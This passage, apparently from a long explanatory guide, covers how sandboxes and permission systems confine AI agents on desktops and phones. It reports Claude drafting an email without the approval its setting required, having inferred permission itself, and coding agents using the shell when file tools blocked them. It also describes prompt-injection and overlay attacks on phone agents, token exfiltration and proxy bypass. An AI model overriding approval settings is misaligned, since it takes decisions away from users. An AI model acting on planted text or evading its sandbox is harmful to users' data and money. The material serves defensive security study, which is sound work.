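- The agent's commands may read and change anything in the "website" folder, except the subfolder "keys".
- They may read, but not change, the installed development tools.
- They may connect to packages.example.com, which supplies code libraries, and to no other address.
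- They may not use the clipboard or the screen.
- Windows refuses access to Ana's other files.

Suppose a process container on Windows enforces this policy, and the agent runs a command to change a heading on the site's home page. The command calls the kernel to open the page for writing. Ana's account and the container's identity both have write access to the page, so Windows opens the file.

Next, a sentence planted in a code library leads the agent to run a command that tries to read a contract in Documents. Ana's account has permission to read the contract, but the container's identity does not, so Windows returns an error. The model may then try to reach the file another way, so the other routes have to be closed as well.

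The exception for "keys" works the same way if the computer supports it. Copilot's sandbox is built on MXC, and according to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, a command fails if the version of Windows cannot guarantee that a denied folder stays closed, rather than running with the folder open. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. As an odd side effect, Copilot's command-line version creates a folder in place of a denied item that does not exist yet, even where a program would later expect a file.

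A request to an unlisted network address may succeed on Windows. Copilot enforces rules about named hosts with a local proxy, a small program that receives outgoing requests and forwards only the permitted ones. If a command tries to send data through it to an unlisted host, such as collect.example.net, the proxy blocks the request. But on Windows the sandbox relies on each program to use the proxy. Malicious code would ignore it, and GitHub acknowledges that a program that does so can connect directly.

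Host rules on Windows also require a setting called "Allow local network", which permits connections to private networks such as Ana's home network. She may therefore have to allow connections to her other devices to use a list of permitted websites, and malicious code can ignore that list. Blocking all outbound connections is a stronger restriction, but the agent can then no longer download code libraries.

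In the fourth request, the command starts a Python script that tries to read the contract. Windows gives the script the command's container identity, so the kernel denies access again. The shell workaround that Li and colleagues found fails here because the restriction applies to the process and every process it starts.

### Finding out what an agent needs

A policy this narrow will probably break something. Suppose the program that builds Ana's site also needs a folder of fonts that nobody thought to list. MXC has three modes that help a developer to find such gaps, according to Clubic:

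- In enforcement mode, the system blocks the attempt to open the fonts, and the build fails.
- In learning mode, it also blocks the attempt, but records it in a report that the developer can read.
- In permissive mode, it allows the attempt and records it.

The reports are available only for process containers on Windows. Permissive mode does not override the system's other protections, so the agent still cannot open a file that Ana's own account cannot open.

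Learning mode is the safer way to draft a policy, because a hijacked agent gains nothing while the developer is watching. But a program often stops at the first refusal, so the developer may have to run it several times to find everything it needs. Permissive mode can find everything in one run, but offers little protection if the agent reads a planted instruction during that run.

Each report lists what a program tried to open, which may differ from what it should be able to open. If text planted by an attacker sends the agent to the Documents folder during the test, the report will list that folder alongside the fonts, and a developer who copies every entry into the policy will give the agent permanent access to it. According to the developer's notes, a related audit option writes a policy automatically. It turns the sandbox off for that run, and Microsoft warns developers never to use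 it with untrusted code.

Microsoft counts a model's output as untrusted code in its description of MXC. Recording therefore suits an agent's fixed tools, such as the program that builds the site, better than the agent itself. Those tools need much the same files each time they run, while the agent's needs change with each of Ana's requests.

### File tools outside the boundary

The traces above covered commands that the agent runs. Coding agents also have built-in tools for reading and editing files, and these may run outside the container. *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, from the documentation for Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, states that in Copilot sessions the sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, and can also cover certain helper programs, such as tool servers. The built-in file tools run outside the sandbox, and the editor checks their requests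 itself.

A built-in file tool is a function that runs inside the editor's own process. When the model calls it to read the contract in Documents, the editor checks the path against its own rules. If those rules allow the read, the editor opens the file under Ana's account rather than the container's identity, and Windows allows this because Ana has permission to read the contract.

The operating system restricts what the agent's shell can reach, but only checks in the editor's code restrict the file tool. If those checks contain a mistake, nothing else blocks the file tool's access. A reviewer who wants to know whether the agent can read a particular file, such as a contract, therefore has to examine both the operating system's restrictions and the editor's code.

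The model can also pass data between the two sides. Suppose the editor lets the file tool read the contract, perhaps because Ana approved such reads last week. The contract's text goes to the model, which can then write it into a shell command that sends it to any address the sandbox allows. This breaks no file rules because the command never opens the contract. Letting Part A of a divided agent send free text to Part B creates the same problem.

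A developer could close the gap by putting the whole agent in the container, including the harness and its file tools. The agent's access tokens and its connection to the model would then have to be inside too. Microsoft says that OpenClaw can now run its main components on Windows using MXC, so products differ in how much they confine. IlSoftware.it likewise notes that the real isolation MXC provides depends on the kind of container and on how each product uses it. Ana can't tell which parts of a product the system restricts just from knowing that it "supports MXC".

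### What Copilot's sandbox allows by default

Copilot's local sandbox is off unless Ana or her employer turns it on. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* explains that commands in the sandbox can connect to the internet and change files in the current project folder and in temporary folders. They cannot read the rest of Ana's home folder, except for selected locations that development tools use.

Together, two of these defaults create a risk. The readable locations include the settings of package managers (programs that download code libraries) and the access tokens stored there, and outbound connections are open to any host. A hijacked command could therefore read a token and send it to an attacker without leaving the sandbox. Ana can prevent this by turning off access to those locations, which will make some installations fail, or by cutting off the internet.

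Copilot protects other secrets better by masking them. Suppose the agent needs a token to upload the finished site to api.example.com. If Ana lists the token as masked, the command receives a meaningless placeholder instead. The command puts the placeholder in the header of an encrypted web request. The local proxy replaces it with the real token only if the request is going to api.example.com, so a request to any other address carries only the placeholder.

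Access control can only grant or refuse access to a secret. Masking partly solves this problem by letting the agent use the token without being able to copy it. The agent can still misuse the token, for example by uploading a defaced home page, because that request goes to the approved address. Copilot automatically masks credentials for Git, the system that stores versions of code, and limits them to the original repository. Masking does not hide secrets stored in ordinary files.

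By default, the model can also request approval to run a blocked command outside the sandbox. Ana sees a prompt describing the command, which runs only if she approves. It then runs with her normal rights, her real secrets and no proxy. She can turn these requests off so that blocked commands stay blocked. While they are on, the sandbox's protection depends on which requests she approves.

A more cautious choice is that the command-line version does not accept sandbox settings from files in a project, so a project that Ana downloads cannot loosen her sandbox that way. In the Copilot app, however, policy changes take effect only when a session starts or restarts. If Ana denies access to a folder while the agent is working, the agent keeps its access until the session restarts. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of delay in withdrawing rights.

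Microsoft's October release did not yet include further controls planned for companies, according to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026). These are rules set through Intune, Microsoft's system for managing company computers, and identity controls that separate an agent's actions from an employee's.

### macOS

On a Mac, MXC's process containers use Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS. A launcher gives the kernel a profile, which lists rules about files, network connections and other resources, and then starts the program under it. The kernel checks the program's requests against these rules, which also apply to any process the program starts.

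For the website policy, the profile would let the agent write in the "website" folder and read the development tools. The agent could change the home page, but neither it nor the Python script could read the contract.

MXC's Seatbelt container cannot on its own limit network access to a named host such as packages.example.com. According to the developer's notes, it rejects rules based on host names, IP addresses or ports, and the documentation suggests using a proxy for lists of hosts. The programmer Simon Willison complained about the missing feature, pointing out that Anthropic's own sandbox software supports such lists and is built on the same foundations.

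Copilot adds the proxy, and GitHub says the macOS sandbox forces every connection through it. A program that ignores the proxy therefore cannot reach collect.example.net on macOS, but it can on Windows. The file rules have the same effect on both systems, but Ana can be more certain on a Mac about where her data can go.

A sandboxed command on a Mac can also accept incoming connections when the proxy is running and local network access is switched on. If the agent starts a preview of Ana's site that listens on all the computer's networks, other devices on her Wi-Fi may be able to open it.

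macOS also has privacy controls that apply without any action by the agent's developer. The system asks Ana before an app opens certain folders, such as Documents and Desktop. Full Disk Access is a much broader permission that she can give to an app in the system settings, and it covers data such as her mail, messages and backups. A backup program has a good reason to need it.

An agent can inherit Full Disk Access from the app that launches it. When Ana starts a command-line agent from the Terminal app, macOS generally treats the agent's requests as Terminal's. If she gave Terminal Full Disk Access months ago to repair a backup, the agent now has it too. A Seatbelt profile can still restrict the agent, because both the profile and the privacy controls must permit an access. Without a profile, only the privacy controls restrict the agent, and Full Disk Access removes most of those.

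### Linux

Linux offers separate tools that developers combine. Three of them matter most for agents, and each restricts something different.

Bubblewrap, which MXC uses by default on Linux, gives a program a private view of the file system. The launcher starts with an empty view and adds the "website" folder with write permission and the development tools with read permission. Ana's Documents folder is not in that view, so when a command tries to open the contract, the kernel reports that the file does not exist, rather than that permission is denied. A script the command starts has the same view, so it gets the same error.

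Landlock works on the ordinary file system. A program gives the kernel a list of folders and the operations allowed in each, and the kernel then blocks anything else. The program can add restrictions later but can never remove them, and its child processes inherit them. None of this requires administrator rights, so a harness could restrict a process just before the process runs the model's command.

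Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that a program makes to the kernel. A filter can forbid a whole type of request, such as mounting a disk. It cannot distinguish the home page from the contract, because a request to open a file contains only the memory address of the file's name, and the filter cannot read the memory at that address. Seccomp therefore cannot replace a list of folders. It does reduce the amount of kernel code that a confined program can reach, and so the number of flaws that might let the program escape.

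The network part of the website policy works better on Linux than on Windows. On Linux, Copilot's sandbox gives commands a private network space, with no direct connection to servers running elsewhere on the computer. Outgoing connections have to pass through the proxy, so a program can't reach an unlisted host by bypassing it. A command can still connect to a preview server it started in its own space.

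Guardian Shell starts each agent in its own group of processes and applies Landlock, seccomp and small monitoring programs inside the kernel (InfoQ, 2026). It can enforce a separate policy for each agent without changes to the agent's code. This is an advantage over MXC, which protects Ana only if the agent's developer has adopted it.

InfoQ also lists stronger forms of separation available on Linux before Microsoft's preview. One is gVisor, which handles most of a program's system calls itself so that fewer reach the real kernel. Another is Kata Containers, which runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine.

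NVIDIA's OpenShell is a system for running agents that work continuously. NVIDIA has connected it to MXC for use on Windows, where it adds to the file controls, strengthens the network controls and manages credentials, according to Clubic. It also controls access to inference services, which run the models that agents use.

That last control concerns a request that did not appear in any of the four traces. Suppose the "website" folder contains a list of Ana's customers. The policy allows a command to read the list, and the harness then includes it in its next message to the model. If the model runs in a company's data centre, the customers' names leave the computer even though the agent has followed every rule about files. For this reason, Visual Studio Code's documentation warns that editing files locally does not keep the data on the user's machine.

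A sandbox around shell commands cannot prevent this, because the harness sends the message from outside the sandbox. A control on inference services would let Ana require a model on her own computer for the folders that hold customer data and allow a larger remote model for the rest. The local model would probably write worse code, but if she chooses the remote one, she is trusting its provider with the list.

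## How do phones limit what an agent can do in other apps?

On a phone, each app runs under its own identity and keeps its files where other apps can't open them. If Ana installs an agent as an ordinary app, it can't read her messages or order anything from a shop's app. Unlike an agent on a desktop, which starts with rights that have to be taken away, it needs extra rights before it is of much use. The harm it can do then depends on how it gets access to other apps.

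An agent can act in another app in two main ways. With screen control, the agent looks at the app's screen and taps on it as a person would. With declared functions, the app's developer lists certain operations, such as creating a calendar event, and the agent asks the phone's operating system to run one of them.

### Operating another app's screen

In screen control, the harness takes a screenshot, the model picks an action such as tapping the third button, and the harness performs the tap and takes another screenshot. The other app's developer does not have to do anything, so this works with almost any app. But it gives the agent much more access than most tasks need, because a screenshot contains whatever is on the screen and a tap can land on any button. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a private notification that arrives while an agent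 is booking a ticket and is captured in the agent's screenshot along with the booking.

Android does not normally let one app operate another, so developers of independent agents use features built for other purposes. One is the accessibility service, which exists for screen readers and similar aids and can read and operate other apps once the user turns it on. Another is the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developers' tool that lets a computer control a phone over a cable or Wi-Fi. Neither is limited to one app, so if Ana turns on an accessibility service to let an agent order groceries, the same service can read what she types into her bank's app.

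Phone makers can give their own assistants special rights. ByteDance's Doubao Mobile Assistant has permission to read the screen's contents directly, capture protected screens and simulate any tap. Zou and colleagues call this "God Mode", because anyone who takes over the assistant has in effect taken over the phone.

Google has built a narrower form of screen control into Android. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, only an assistant that the phone maker has preloaded can use it, and only with a privileged permission called ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL. The assistant requests a session for up to six apps, and Android asks Ana whether the assistant may operate them. If she agrees, the apps open on a virtual display in the background, where the assistant can take screenshots, tap, swipe and type, and Ana can take over.

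Ana cannot give this permission to an agent she has downloaded. Android Authority reports that only apps signed with a certificate on a list inside the operating system can hold it. A change to Android's source code, recorded in e Foundation's *Move the core computer control logic to system server*, also moved the main control logic out of the assistant's process and left the assistant a small set of safe operations. This makes the limits harder to tamper with than rules in a harness that runs with the agent's own rights.

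Google's Gemini assistant can control the screen through a test feature called screen automation. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, the feature works only in certain apps, on Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 phones in the United States and on Galaxy S26 phones in Korea. Users can choose "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow" for the feature as a whole. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* states that Gemini can access only the apps the user allows, and that Google will add a setting to turn on automation for specific apps later in 2026.

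### Calling functions that an app declares

Android's system for declared functions is called AppFunctions and works on Android 16 and later. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes how a call works:

1. A developer writes a function such as "create calendar event", with a title and a start time as inputs, and describes it in plain language.
2. Android adds the function to an index of everything that apps on the phone have declared.
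3. The assistant looks up the available functions, and its model picks one and fills in the inputs.
4. The app runs the function and returns a result, such as the new event.

The assistant calls a function in the app and never sees the app's screen. For example, Google (2026) announced that when a Galaxy S26 user asks for pictures of their cat, Gemini can call a function in Samsung's Gallery app and show the photos it returns. An app can also return permission to open a particular item, according to Google's *android.app.appfunctions*. Like a file handle in a capability system, this permission gives the assistant access to one photo without giving it the whole library.

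To find or call another app's functions, an assistant needs the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission. According to Google's overview, Android grants it "only to authorized system assistants". An app can call its own functions without the permission, but an independent agent such as OpenClaw cannot use the permission to reach Ana's calendar. A code change by MingWei (2025), *Update AppSearch visibility for EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission*, also requires the caller to count as a valid agent.

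Even Gemini can use few of these functions so far. Google said in May 2026 that Gemini's access was still in private preview with trusted testers. Developers can now apply to a developer preview, but until the connected app is published, only testers they have listed can use its functions through Gemini. TecnoAndroid reported in September that almost no developers had built any such functions.

How well declared functions confine an agent depends on what developers declare. One of Google's example functions searches email for any term and returns summaries of the matching messages. A hijacked assistant could use it to search for "password reset". A function that returned only the date of Ana's next flight would reveal far less, but a developer would have to think of it and build it.

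From Android 17, apps can no longer see which assistant is calling their functions, because Android leaves the caller's name blank. Google wants functions to behave the same way for every caller. A bank therefore cannot offer a more limited function to an assistant it distrusts, and has to rely on Android to keep unsuitable callers out.

### How Siri reaches apps

Apple relies mainly on functions that apps declare. Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (2026) explains that developers describe their app's content, such as messages or photos, and the actions it supports. Siri can run an action only if it follows a schema, a template Apple has defined for a common operation such as sending a message. Actions without a schema can still appear elsewhere, such as in the Shortcuts app.

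Siri can also work with what is on the screen. If a developer has linked each message in a chat to its description, Ana can say "Forward the last one" and Siri can identify the message. The session describes no way for Siri to tap through an app's screens. On this account, Siri can search only content that developers have made available to it and perform only actions that have a schema.

Apple's developer talk *Secure your app* warns that an attacker can still use prompt injection to misuse available actions. The attacker might change an action's inputs, so that a message meant for Ana's mother goes to the attacker. The attacker might also change which action runs, so that Siri responds to a request to summarise an email by opening a malicious web page and sending the email's text to it.

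Apple's main safeguard is a check that runs after the model has chosen an action and before the app carries it out. Each schema has a risk rating based on what the action does (deleting photos counts as destructive, for example), and the system combines this rating with the current state of the phone. If the combined risk is high, the action runs only if the user confirms it. Some actions also require the user to unlock the phone. Apple's sample code requires unlocking by default for deleting photos, and developers can set confirmation and unlocking requirements themselves, according to *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*.

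Google may be loosening limits on locked phones. Android Authority's *Locked device?* (2026) describes code suggesting that trusted Android apps could soon see and control the screen while the phone is locked.

Apple has made at least one exception to its preference for declared functions. In iOS 27, the Passwords app can go through websites and change the user's passwords by itself. It first asks for temporary access to verification codes in Messages or Mail, 9to5Mac reports.

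### Booking a ride in two ways

Suppose Ana tells Gemini to book a ride to the airport, and her ride app has declared no functions. Gemini may show her a plan for approval, and Android asks her whether Gemini may operate the ride app. Once she agrees, the app opens on the virtual display.

The first screenshot shows Ana's home address, her recent trips and an advertisement. The model types "airport", picks a result and chooses a car. A later screenshot shows the price and the last digits of her payment card. When the model reaches the "Confirm" button, Gemini is supposed to stop and let Ana finish the booking.

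Now suppose the app's developer has declared two functions. One takes a pick-up point and a destination and returns a price, a time and a quote number. The other takes a quote number and books that ride. Gemini calls the quote function and receives "€38, 14:10, quote 512". It shows Ana the price, and if she agrees, it calls the booking function with that quote number. The app charges the card it has on file and returns "booked".

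| | Screen control | Declared functions |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Whatever the ride app displays, including addresses, past trips, card digits and messages | The descriptions of the two functions, and the price, time and quote number |
| What it could do | Book or cancel rides, message the driver, change the saved address or payment card | Request quotes and book rides |
| What planted text could lead it to do | Any of these | Book an unwanted ride or send the car to the wrong place |
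| Who sets the limits inside the app | Nobody, unless the app demands a password or fingerprint | The app's developer |

Declared functions confine the agent better here. With them, a hijacked agent can still waste €38 of Ana's money, but it can't redirect all her future rides or read where she has been. Neither method prevents the agent from misunderstanding which airport she means. The app could reduce the remaining risk by showing its own confirmation screen before charging the card.

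Siri could use similar functions on an iPhone if Apple had a schema for booking rides, and Apple's risk check would run before Siri booked the ride.

An agent that can both call an app's functions and operate its screen could get around a narrow function. If a ride app declared only the quote function, for example, an agent might open the app's screen and tap "Confirm", just as coding agents used the shell when their file tool blocked an action. According to Google's help page, Gemini can't do this because its screen automation does not work on apps available as Connected Apps, Gemini's system for links to other apps.

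### Limits and intentions

Google's descriptions of Gemini mix limits that Android enforces with rules that Gemini is supposed to follow. A reader can easily tell them apart by asking what would happen if the model tried to take a forbidden action.

| Safeguard | If the model acts against it | Enforced by the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved assistants can control screens or call other apps' functions | Android refuses the request | Yes |
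| The user must approve the apps in a Gemini session | Android does not start the session | Yes |
| Gemini sticks to actions relevant to the task | It can still tap other buttons in an approved app | No |
| Gemini asks before it buys something | The purchase may go through | No |
| Gemini hands over to the user for passwords and payment details | It may type in details it already has | No |
| Siri's system asks the user to confirm a high-risk action | The action does not run without confirmation | Yes, if the system rates the risk as high |

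Google's wording reflects the difference. It says Gemini can "only access" the apps Ana allows, but is "designed to" require confirmation before purchases. On its help page, Google lists buying something without permission among the mistakes Gemini might make, and warns that planted text could lead Gemini to place an order or change a delivery address. Google calls monitoring the most important protection and holds users responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases, so Ana has to watch the task even though she delegated it to save effort.

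Apple's confirmation is stronger because it is carried out by the system rather than by a model that may have been hijacked. But Apple's talk does not give the exact rule for deciding which actions are high-risk, so a developer who always wants a confirmation should require one explicitly.

App makers can add their own enforced limits. A ride app could require a fingerprint before each payment, and an assistant that can only tap and type could not supply one. An app can also mark a screen as secure. In tests by Zou and colleagues, Doubao could not take screenshots of such a screen. However, marking a screen as secure also prevents the agent from helping with anything on it.

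Google also plans to show which assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used. Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) reports that a test version of Android 17 has a dashboard of the agents on the phone. These records could help Ana notice an unwanted order, but only after the agent has placed it.

### Attacks on independent phone agents

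Independent agents cannot get Google's special permissions, and the channels they use instead, which were made for other purposes, are easy to attack. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source frameworks that phone makers do not build into their products: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. Each runs on a PC, receives screenshots from the phone and controls it through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB).

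Zhang and colleagues wrote a malicious Android app and installed it on two ordinary phones. The app had no control over the operating system. They tried seven attacks, running each one 20 times for each agent. One attack needed no permissions, and the others used permissions that people commonly grant to utility apps.

| What the malicious app did | Vulnerable agents |
|---|---|
| Displayed text too faint for people to notice | 5 of 5 |
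| Placed text in parts of the image that the phone's physical shape hides | 5 of 5 |
| Covered a real app with a fake login page | 5 of 5 |
| Altered a screenshot before the agent received it | 4 of 5 |
| Intercepted text on its way from the agent to the phone's keyboard | 3 of 5 |
| Read typed text through an accessibility service | 5 of 5 |
| Used the agent to run a command on the PC | 4 of 5 |

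The attacks succeeded in 31 of the 35 combinations of agent and attack, and every agent was vulnerable to at least six of the seven attacks. The attacks were also reliable. All five agents entered the user's login details into the fake page in every trial, and altered screenshots worked in at least 19 of 20 trials against each of the four agents vulnerable to them.

The hidden-text tests counted an attack as successful if the model could read the text. In the test with faint text, six models read a harmless phrase, which contained no instruction, in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level of faintness. This shows that an attacker can get an instruction to the model without Ana seeing it, but not how often the model would follow it.

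In a separate demonstration against AppAgent, the researchers did get the model to follow hidden instructions. The user asked the agent to send a friend a message, and the malicious app combined three attacks to run a command on the user's PC. Android's isolation would normally confine such an app to the phone, but the agent passed the attacker's text to the PC and ran it with the agent's own rights, much like Hardy's compiler.

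Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions would not have reliably helped. Open-AutoGLM has a confirmation prompt, but The Hacker News points out that it appears only when the model classifies an action as sensitive, and the model does so based on a screen the attacker can change. Instead, Zhang and colleagues recommend using the type of action to decide when to ask, as Apple's risk ratings do in part.

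Ordinary code can fix several of the weaknesses. MobA sends screenshots to the PC without saving them on the phone, so the malicious app has no file to alter. Open-AutoGLM prevents the PC from running text as a command. Zhang and colleagues know of no straightforward software fix for text in the hidden parts of the screen.

The attacks require a malicious app on the phone, an agent in the middle of a task and, for these agents, debugging turned on. Zhang told The Hacker News that the team had no evidence that anyone had used the attacks outside a controlled setting. On 17 July, The Hacker News found that the code behind several weaknesses was still in place, and the maintainers had not replied to the researchers.

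Agents that avoid screenshots are still exposed to prompt injection. *Not an A11y* (2026) examines such attacks on MobileRun and Mobile-Use, two agents that mainly read the structured description of the screen that Android gives to accessibility services. Apps supply the text in that description, so an attacker can plant instructions in it.

Zhang and colleagues left built-in assistants and iPhones out of their study, so its numbers don't cover Gemini or Siri. But screen control can also fail in a commercial assistant. Zou and colleagues gave a malicious app overlay and accessibility permissions on a phone with Doubao, which works on a virtual display, as Gemini does. The app showed a fake error message on that display but not on the user's own screen, and Doubao clicked the message's button. Google lets users watch Gemini's display live, but this would help only if they were watching when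 such a message appeared.

### Aura, a proposed operating system for agents

Zou and colleagues propose replacing screen control with a design called Aura. A system agent interprets Ana's request and plans the steps but cannot operate any apps. Each app has its own agent, which runs in a sandbox and receives only the information it needs. A trusted component called the Agent Kernel handles every message between the agents and is meant to work like Anderson's reference monitor. If the phone cannot verify the Agent Kernel's code at startup, no agent can run.

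Some of Aura's protection comes from fixed rules:

- Each agent has a signed identity card that lists the most it may ever do and the web domains it may contact. The kernel refuses a calculator's request for Ana's contacts, whatever reason the model gives.
- The kernel pauses sensitive operations, such as payments, reading contacts, installing software and sending data out, so that it can check them.
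- It labels data from websites, other apps and the clipboard as untrusted. Such data cannot go into a sensitive operation until Ana approves it.

When Ana's ride agent tries to pay for a trip to a destination it took from an email, the destination is still labeled untrusted, so the kernel requires her approval before the payment can use it. Anything a model derives from untrusted data also gets the label, so the system doesn't have to work out which words in an email affected the model's output. But most useful tasks involve outside data, so Ana might get so many requests that she starts approving them without reading them.

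Other parts of Aura depend on models. One model selects the permissions a request needs, within the limits on the identity card. The kernel puts markers around outside text and instructs the system agent's model to ignore any commands inside them, but the model may follow them anyway. Another model, the validator, compares each sensitive operation with Ana's request and either allows it or prompts her for a decision. App agents also use models to refuse harmful content. In an optional faster mode, the kernel lets an agent repeat a type of operation that has passed once while the validator runs in the background, so a harmful action may finish before the validator flags it.

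The researchers compared Aura with two versions of Doubao on 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench, a set of safety tests for phone agents. Thirty-five were routine, such as setting alarms, and 45 tested whether the agent would do something harmful.

| | Doubao Standard | Doubao Pro | Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks completed | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | 33 of 35 (94.3%) |
| Harmful tasks carried out | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | 18 of 45 (40.0%) | 2 of 45 (4.4%) |
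| Average time per routine task | about 441 s | about 513 s | about 69 s |

The comparison favours Aura for reasons mostly unrelated to its security design. Doubao had to operate real apps through their screens. Aura used a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, and ran on a simulated phone with mock interfaces that returned clear answers. Developers of real apps would first have to build such interfaces, and few Android developers have done so, even for Google.

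The safety figures also provide little evidence about prompt injection. Only ten of the 45 harmful tasks involved it, and both versions of Doubao already resisted all ten. Doubao's failures were all among the other 35, which covered private information, offensive content, bias and ethics. In one task, the user asked the assistant to forward a memo that contained a passcode and an instruction not to include the passcode in the message. Doubao sent the passcode anyway, and Aura's validator blocked it.

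That success came from a model's judgement, as did Aura's refusals in the other two cases the researchers describe in detail. The validator also mistakenly blocked a harmless operation in one of the two routine tasks that Aura failed. The researchers did not test Aura without the validator, so the results do not show how much protection its fixed rules would provide alone.

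## Who decides what an agent may reach?

A device can enforce every rule and still let an agent leak Ana's contracts if one of the rules gives the agent access to them. Ana can write the rules herself, through settings and her answers to prompts. A program's developer can declare what the program needs. An administrator, such as the IT department at Ana's job, can set a mandatory policy that she can't override. A model can also infer the permissions from her request.

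| Author of the rules | Who does the work | How it tends to fail | How the agent can influence the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The user, at each prompt or in the settings | Approves too much, from habit or uncertainty | It chooses what to ask for and how to justify it |
| Developer | The developer, once per program | Lists more than most tasks need | Very little, unless it can edit the list |
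| Administrator | IT staff, once for many people | One rule does not suit everybody's work | Very little, unless it can edit the settings |
| Model | Almost nobody, unless the user checks the result | Misjudges what the task needs | A great deal, if the model reads text from the agent or from strangers |

In many products, more than one party decides what an agent may reach. On Windows, for example, an administrator turns on agent workspaces, and users then decide whether agents may open their personal folders.

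### What researchers propose and what companies sell

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. They included only proposals that let individual users influence the rules. The commercial agents were the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode (which operates a remote browser), and the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex.

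They classify each system by how it handles three steps:

- Specification is how a person states a rule. The options range from no say at all, through plain language and fixed choices such as "always" or "never", to writing a program.
- Derivation is how the system turns that statement into the rule it stores. It may keep the user's choice exactly, translate it with ordinary code, or have a model translate or predict it.
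- Enforcement is how the system catches violations. Ordinary code may do this, or a model, or the user in answer to a prompt. Some systems simply rely on the agent to comply.

Suppose Ana writes, "Never send my contracts to strangers." A model might turn this into a rule that blocks attachments from her Contracts folder to anyone outside her address book. Ordinary code then checks each email against the rule. Even if the code works correctly, a contract in her Downloads folder is unprotected because the model's rule covers only the Contracts folder.

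Twelve of the 21 proposals are designed to save users work, mostly by accepting plain language or predicting the rules. Eleven state their rules in a formal language precise enough to analyse. Twelve enforce their rules without a model's judgement. None does all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

The commercial agents are better at letting users change their minds, but they mostly offer a choice between frequent prompts and review by a model. Michael and Roesner also found several places where the settings were misleading about what the product did.

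Claude's chatbot had three settings for each tool action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With email drafts set to "Needs approval", Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that no approval was required. Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the request. A draft does little harm, but the setting implies that a person, not the model, will decide. Users could not turn this behaviour off without losing the tool. The researchers reproduced it at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

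In Claude Cowork, they found no way to withdraw an agent's access to a folder within the app. New sessions started without the access, but a reopened session still had it. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, while its agent mode had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. Codex was more open about its model reviewer, which was off by default and had a visible switch, but the switch applied to every tool in the session.

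Because these tests were of closed products, they show how the products behaved but not why. Most of the tests date from May and June 2026, and the companies may have changed the products since.

### Consent fatigue

People faced too many permission prompts before AI agents existed. Early Android phones listed an app's permissions when the user installed it, and iPhones asked the user when an app first requested access to something. *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), by Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, reviewed the studies of the time and noted that people paid little attention to Android's lists and barely understood them. Prompts were a problem too, because someone who has just pressed "Take photo" finds a question about the camera pointless and learns to dismiss such questions.

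An agent can ask for approval dozens of times in an afternoon. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

A controlled test by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that reviews commands, blocked 89% of the same commands.

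Anthropic sells the product that uses this classifier. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But the stakes were just as low at the start of a session, so they can't easily explain why the testers became less vigilant. The drop in vigilance may partly reflect which testers had the longest sessions.

People review plans more carefully than individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. Plans come up less often, and each describes a whole piece of work, which is easier to judge than one line of shell code.

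Tired users also write rules that are far too broad. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules approve any Python program, which can do nearly anything the user running it can. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off altogether.

Sandboxes reduce permission prompts because the agent needs no approval for what it does inside them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that sandboxed agents at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies measured different products in different ways, so the gap between the figures is weak evidence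 of which sandbox is better.

If an agent used to ask 100 questions a day, an 84% reduction would leave 16. Those would mostly be about steps outside the sandbox, such as connecting to a new website, so they would deserve more attention than the 84 that disappeared. However, somebody has to set the sandbox's limits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring.

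Designers can also make the remaining questions easier to answer. The file system in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) prompts the user about a particular file when a program tries to open it. Ana might not know what a command called "build.sh" will do, but she can tell that it shouldn't open her tax return. If she doesn't answer in time, the system denies access.

### Do rules set in advance help?

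Ana could avoid many prompts by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven, such as reading bank transactions while planning a trip, went beyond the request.

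One group of participants approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Decide on every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
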